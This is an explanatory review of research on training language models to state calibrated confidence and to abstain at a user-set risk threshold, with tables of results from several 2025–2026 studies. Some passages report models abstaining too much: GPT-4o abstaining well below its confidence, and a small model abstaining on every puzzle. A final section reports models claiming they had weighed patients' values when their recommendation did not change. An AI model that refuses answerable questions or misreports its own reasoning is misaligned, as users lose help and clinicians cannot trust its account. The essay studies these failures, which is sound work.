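According to Damani and colleagues' theorem, the policy with the highest reward is both accurate and calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two goals still conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question, and the answers it gives with more confidence are more often right. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making its confident answers rarer, but this also makes right answers rarer. Ma and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the direction that improves calibration fastest points partly against the direction that improves accuracy fastest.

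The theorem describes where training should end up and the proof describes a single step, so they don't contradict each other. But the proof is weaker than it looks, because it holds the model's accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, and an overconfident model also becomes better calibrated by getting more answers right. A model that states its confidence can also lower that confidence without changing its answer.

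RLCR's reward may create a different problem. If the model states confidence q, a right answer scores 2q points more than a wrong one, compared with 1 point more under the plain correctness reward. The difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.4 at 20%, so RLCR strengthens the incentive to be right when confidence is above 50% and weakens it below. Any loss of accuracy should appear mainly on hard problems, where a calibrated model has low confidence.

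Ma and colleagues' results roughly fit this. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary training and with RLCR, and asked both models to state their confidence. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and ordinary training 40.0%. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR scored 90.2% and ordinary training 88.0%. In programming, RLCR scored 5.3 points below ordinary training's 32.0% on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 points below its 94.4% on HumanEval+. The AIME result is shaky because the gap amounts to only about two of that year's 30 problems.

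Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the answer and the confidence separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target that combines whether that answer was right with the success rate of a group of attempts at the same question. If five of eight attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one.

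Across five mathematics tests, DCPO got 60.8% of answers right with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR got 56.5% right with an ECE of 0.139. When the researchers combined DCPO's two rewards into one, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. Keeping the rewards separate helped DCPO, but its confidence reward uses absolute error, whereas RLCR's uses the Brier score, so this result doesn't show how much RLCR would gain from separating its rewards.

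Other researchers have since repeated the comparison between RLCR and ordinary checked-answer training. In one of these studies, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with five confidence methods on the same mathematics data.

| Study | Model and test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RLCR |
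|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek R1), mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

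(In Ma and colleagues' study, the ordinary model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, which makes RLCR's loss look larger.)

The loss in accuracy is usually two points or less, and in one study RLCR was more accurate. An inherent conflict between accuracy and calibration would produce a more consistent loss. The 7-point drop for the Llama model is still a warning, and nobody has explained it. Fan, Gao and colleagues point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) that Ma and colleagues' own analysis also finds that calibration need not reduce accuracy at the optimum. The dispute is therefore about how training reaches that optimum. Separate rewards seem a sensible precaution, especially on hard problems, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison DCPO was no more accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%).

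### Adding other signals of doubt

Lee and Lee's RL-ARC is meant to reduce the loss of accuracy by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It subtracts a penalty from RLCR's reward. When the answer is right, the penalty is for any gap between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, the penalty is for confidence in the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reached 56.5% accuracy on mathematics, close to the 56.9% from ordinary training, and its ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR.

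ECE may have fallen because these penalties make underconfidence the best policy. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is 60% sure of its answer earns the most by stating about 48% confidence. Lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence will improve its ECE whether or not the model understands its own reasoning better. Lee and Lee's tests are consistent with this explanation. The penalty on wrong answers accounted for the whole improvement in ECE, and AUROC on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so that model's confidence became somewhat more informative.

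Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the right-or-wrong result with a measure of how much a model's answers vary. They sample several answers to each question, convert them to vectors that represent their meaning, and calculate the entropy of the similarities between them. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they split evenly between two unrelated meanings. They use a curve fitted to checked answers to convert the entropy into a probability of error, which becomes the target for the model's stated uncertainty.

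The reward is based on the absolute difference between the stated uncertainty and this target. That would encourage extreme claims if the target were 0 or 1, but here the target is already a probability, so the model gets the highest reward by stating it. The researchers fixed the answers in advance, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, so training couldn't reduce accuracy.

With the entropy target, ECE on trivia and search questions fell from 0.42 to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a Brier reward using the same fixed answers. On GSM8K, which the model hadn't trained on, ECE was 0.03 with the entropy target and 0.33 with the Brier reward. But the two rewards were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.82 and 0.83 on the trivia and search questions, and 0.67 for both on GSM8K). The entropy target mainly improved the overall level of confidence, and one unfamiliar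 dataset isn't enough to show how reliably that improvement carries over. Like other measures based on repeated answers, entropy also doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from knowledge.

### Why confidence gets stuck on a few values

Models rarely use the whole confidence scale. Before confidence training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only adjust what a model produces, so a model that states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other gets very little training signal that 40% would earn a higher reward. Even after RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

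Wang and colleagues addressed this by teaching the model to use more of the confidence scale before RLCR training. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. They then trained the model to imitate equal numbers of examples at every confidence level, but to imitate the reasoning only from right answers. With this extra step, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on unfamiliar tasks, and its accuracy rose slightly.

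Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar warm-up on 500 mathematics examples, which improved calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. Their examples contained uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1. Wang and colleagues instead used the model's own answers, which may have disturbed its existing abilities less.

CREDO, a method from Fan and colleagues, reserves two tokens for high and low confidence and uses their relative probability as the confidence score, instead of sampling a number. Training can adjust this score directly, including towards values the model has never written. Because the score isn't part of the answer's text, the developer has to display it to users separately.

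### What carries over to open-ended questions

Developers have no answer key for scoring confidence when someone asks for career advice or an explanation of a contract. They could train confidence on questions that do have answer keys and hope that the calibration carries over. The results on MedQA and RLCR's unfamiliar tasks are encouraging, but those tests also have short, checkable answers.

Entropy targets may be easier to extend to open-ended questions because they need checked answers only to fit the curve. However, answers to these questions can vary for good reasons, such as when two different pieces of advice are both sound, and the method would count that variation as doubt about the facts.

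Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as judge, or a preference model trained on human preferences, could supply the missing correctness signal. The preference model would have to estimate the probability that an answer is right, on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt, whereas an ordinary preference score measures appeal and has no fixed zero. Developers would need to train it on answers that experts have individually marked right or wrong, and check its calibration on other answers marked the same way.

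The preference model wouldn't have to be certain which answers are right. Suppose it gives half of a set of answers a 50% chance of being right and the other half 90%, and the language model can't tell the two halves apart. Under a squared-error reward, the language model earns the highest expected reward by stating 70% for each answer, which matches how often the answers are right if the preference model's estimates are calibrated. The preference model should judge the claims with the stated confidence and any hedges removed, because otherwise its bias toward confident wording could affect the reward.

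Keeping the answer and the confidence separate matters more here than in mathematics, because a language model that can change its answer during training can raise its reward by writing persuasive false answers that the preference model rates as correct. When the answer is fixed, the language model can only learn to predict that rating. Its confidence will still reflect the preference model's mistakes, but it can't cause new ones by writing more persuasively.

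Tan and colleagues' theory covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, but a long answer can be partly right. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A single score of 60% would make every claim look doubtful, so the preference model would have to judge each claim separately.

Tasks with many steps are harder still. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) observes that existing methods, including RLCR, calibrate confidence in a single immediate output, not in whether an agent will eventually complete a long task. A coding agent that states 80% confidence at the start is predicting its own later decisions as well as the facts. A judge may not be able to score that prediction until the work is finished.

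## Experiments on adapting answers to a stated tolerance for error

Someone preparing a pub quiz can tolerate more mistakes than someone checking a drug dose. Ideally, one model would serve both, answering freely at a low risk threshold t and abstaining more as t rises. A reward that penalises errors according to t makes this the best policy in theory, but models given t in the prompt have mostly failed to follow it. It has usually worked better to have the model estimate its chance of being right and let a program compare that estimate with t.

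### Stating the threshold or stating the confidence

Wu and colleagues first tried putting the threshold in the prompt. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, and each prompt gave a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The model's error rate fell during training, so the penalties made it more cautious, but it abstained about equally often whatever t was. It refused too often at t = 0, where errors carried no penalty and it should always have answered, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. This was a preliminary run with results for only 60 training steps, so longer training might have worked better.

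They then removed t from the prompt and trained the model to state its confidence, using the reward averaged over all thresholds. Afterwards a program withheld any answer whose confidence was below t. With this method, raising t can never turn an abstention into an answer, and a user can change t without retraining.

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues divide the number of right answers shown by the number of wrong ones. They average both numbers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, take the ratio, and compare it with the ratio when the model always answers:

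gain = log[(average right / average wrong) / (right at t = 0 / wrong at t = 0)].

An answer with 70% confidence is shown at 70% of the thresholds, so each answer counts in proportion to its confidence. The gain is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's average confidence when right to its average confidence when wrong. A model that averages 90% when right and 45% when wrong has a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that always states the same confidence has a gain of 0.

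The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the gain, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Model | Accuracy when always answering | Gain | Right answers per wrong one, always answering | Right answers per wrong one, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary checked-answer training | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
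| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.515 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The main result is a gain of 0.806 for the small model, against 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did, but GPT-5 gave more right answers per wrong one because it was much more accurate. The comparison also favours the small model, which had trained on mathematics with this reward, while GPT-5 was only prompted to give its confidence. On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-5 had the higher gain (0.498, against 0.411 for the best trained version).

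The small model's gain on SimpleQA is still impressive, because it had trained only on mathematics and its gain before that training was 0.066. However, the gain does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. The trained model got only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its calibration error was 0.46, so it was far too confident. A user who set t to 75% could not be sure that 75% of the answers shown were right.

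Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful step is wasteful, so Wu and colleagues also trained versions that give a confidence for each step, which lets a program highlight the steps below t. The training data only recorded whether the final answer was right, so they combined the step scores into one. If the scores are multiplied, the model can be overconfident in individual steps and still give a wrong answer a low score, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Using the lowest score instead forces the model to mark at least one step as doubtful when the answer is wrong. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, this method produced a gain of 0.301 on individual steps, compared with 0.183 for multiplication and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

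### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train a separate model for each level of caution, with the penalty fixed during training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset with penalties from 0 to 10. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 10 to 91%. The table shows the results for three of the models, with the score each would get per 100 problems under penalties of 0, 1 and 10 points per error.

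| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these three models does best at the penalty it trained with. The small penalty removed almost half the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

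Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one adjustable model, drawing the penalty at random from the same set and stating it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 across the separate models. The adjustable model also did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average. The researchers suggest that training treated the changing penalty partly as noise and settled on a policy suited to the average. Wu and colleagues' first experiment failed in much the same way.

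The separate models also beat a model trained to state its confidence, with the threshold applied afterwards, whenever errors were penalised. The difference was greatest at high penalties. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their method with separate models, so their success doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. A threshold of 91% requires confidence scores that distinguish 85% from 95%, but models tend to state only a few values near the top of the scale.

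A developer who wants to serve many kinds of user would have to train and store several models. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest using them in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing a problem to the next whenever a model abstains. With all five models, the sequence got 90.0% of MATH problems right and 10.0% wrong. Stopping before the model with no penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as using the penalty-1 model alone.

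### Why the cost of an error can vanish during training

Adjustable models may fail partly because of how reinforcement learning compares answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that the penalty for an error can cancel out of the training signal. Their reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which favours answering exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The model samples several responses to each question, and training reinforces each response according to its reward minus the average reward of the others.

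Suppose a model samples four responses. If all four are answers, t lowers every reward by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward removes it. If one is an abstention, subtracting the average does not remove t.

| Sampled responses | Threshold t | Signal for the right answer | Signal for each wrong answer | Signal for the abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong | 0.6 | +1.00 | −0.33 | none sampled |
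| One right, three wrong | 0.9 | +1.00 | −0.33 | none sampled |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | 0.6 | +0.80 | −0.53 | +0.27 |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | 0.9 | +0.70 | −0.63 | +0.57 |

When the responses include an abstention, the abstention's signal is t minus the share of the other responses that are right. A model needs this signal to learn when to abstain, but rarely gets it if it almost never abstains. The cancellation is exact only for this reward. With Reinforced Hesitation's reward, if every response is an answer, a larger penalty multiplies all the signals by the same factor but still doesn't push the model towards abstaining.

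The opposite problem arises when every response is an abstention. All the rewards are then 0, so there is nothing to reinforce and the model can get stuck. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about who is lying. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, though it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. It presumably recovered on the easy puzzles because it kept attempting a few and got some right.

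Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with inconclusive results. In one version the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt, and in another it always used 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by about 2 percentage points in both versions, so there was no sign that matching the reward to the prompt helped.

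They got a clearer result by leaving the answers unchanged and training a separate copy of the model to estimate whether each answer was right. A program showed the answer only if the estimate was above t. On TriviaQA, this system answered about 41% of questions at t = 0.65 and got 16% of those wrong; at t = 0.85, it answered about 21% and got 11% of those wrong. These error rates are within the 35% and 15% that the thresholds allow. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, 46% and 34% of the answers shown were wrong, so always abstaining would have scored better. The estimates had been calibrated on TriviaQA and were too high for the new questions.

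Imitation training avoids the cancellation because a developer can include as many abstentions as needed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, one model answered less often as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made this model answer 93% of questions at 0.75. It had evidently learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt wording.

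### Whether models follow a threshold without special training

Most users will tell an existing model how careful to be. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error and told the models to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With one point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100 for an error, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

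Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models responded much more to a stated threshold. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and first measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, with no option to abstain. They then told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%, and estimated how heavily each model weighed its own confidence against the threshold. The correct weight is 1, which means that one point of confidence offsets one point of threshold.

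| Model | Weight on its own confidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |

GPT-4o and Qwen gave too much weight to their own confidence, so changing the threshold affected them less than it should have. Only Gemma gave its confidence too little weight.

GPT-4o was also much too cautious. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

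1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence this is about 46%, although the model should have answered at any threshold up to 80%. At 60% confidence it is only about 10%. The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. By the same fit, GPT-4o would still abstain about 30% of the time when it was 80% confident and the user asked for only 20%.

These models seem to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues added a direction associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activations. Gemma abstained 7% of the time at the strongest high-confidence setting and 67% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting. So the models can abstain when unsure without any special training, but their confidence threshold for doing so is in the wrong place.

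Prompt wording had a large effect too. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so its results show what it can do with a well-chosen prompt.

Moon's study shows that models can abstain often without adapting to the stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and stated the score that Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for an abstention. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention,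 but it reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention was already at 93% at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise, and a model that thought nearly all its answers were probably wrong would be right to abstain at every threshold. Moon addresses this in two ways. Four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, but the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. Moon also told the 12 main versions the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher on this comparison (0.46 and 0.31), but they still barely adjusted when deciding about their own answers.

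Differences in model size and prompting could explain the studies' results. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and told them to estimate their confidence before comparing it with the threshold. Moon's prompt also told models to abstain below the threshold, but it didn't ask for that estimate first. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' own test, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all scored worse than if they had always abstained. Larger models therefore seem to respond to a threshold at least sometimes, though none of these studies shows a model following one accurately.

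Moon's open models also did better when the threshold was applied outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "yes" into a calibrated estimate, and showed the answer only if the estimate was above t. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This worked when the calibration questions resembled the test questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the system scored worse than always abstaining at 0.75, just as Terven and colleagues' did on NQ-Open. With an outside threshold, abstention can't fall as t rises, but accuracy on new kinds of questions may still be lower than t.

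### Patients' statements about risk

Patients rarely express their tolerance for error as a probability. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models adjust to ordinary statements. He took a cancer case and a heart case from the notes of a programme for low-income patients in the United States, and added a sentence about the patient's preferences. In one version the patient was willing to take higher risks for a chance at a better outcome, and in another the patient wanted the safest option even if it might help less. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Adding the average shifts that Basu reports to each model's default rating gives these results:

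| Model | No stated preference | Willing to take risks | Wants the safest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

On average, the recommendations shifted by 1.4 points for patients willing to take risks and by 1.1 points for those who wanted safety. These are large shifts, given a maximum of 4, especially for Claude and Gemini, which could fall by only one point from their defaults. Basu describes the models' overall response to patients' values as modest, at 3% to 7% of the maximum. That conflicts with his own index, which averages 13% to 27% across all the preferences he tested, including ones about cost and natural remedies.

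The four models' default ratings differed by up to 1.5 points, but their average ratings were the same when the patient expressed a willingness to take risks. The choice of model therefore matters most for patients who state no preference. Whenever the patient's values were provided, every model's response included a statement that it had taken them into account, even when the rating didn't move. A clinician therefore can't tell from that statement whether the advice changed.

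This small pilot had two cases with one run of each, and the models rated their own recommendations. It also measures something different from t, because someone who accepts a risky operation for a chance of a cure may still want the model to be very sure of the facts about it. In terms of the treatment threshold, the patient's statement changes the value placed on each outcome, but neither the patient nor the model turned that into a required probability of being right.

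Patients, clinicians and developers may want different thresholds, and these studies barely address whose should prevail. Wu and colleagues let the user set t. Mohamadi and colleagues have the developer choose the penalty, based on the harm of errors in the field and the cost of checking answers. Basu worries about patients who have little power to override a recommendation that a model has influenced, and supports labels disclosing each model's default values to doctors and patients.

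The choice of method partly determines who controls the tolerance for error. If the developer builds the penalty for errors into the model, a patient or clinician can change it only by switching models. If the model states its confidence instead, each person can apply their own threshold to the same answer.
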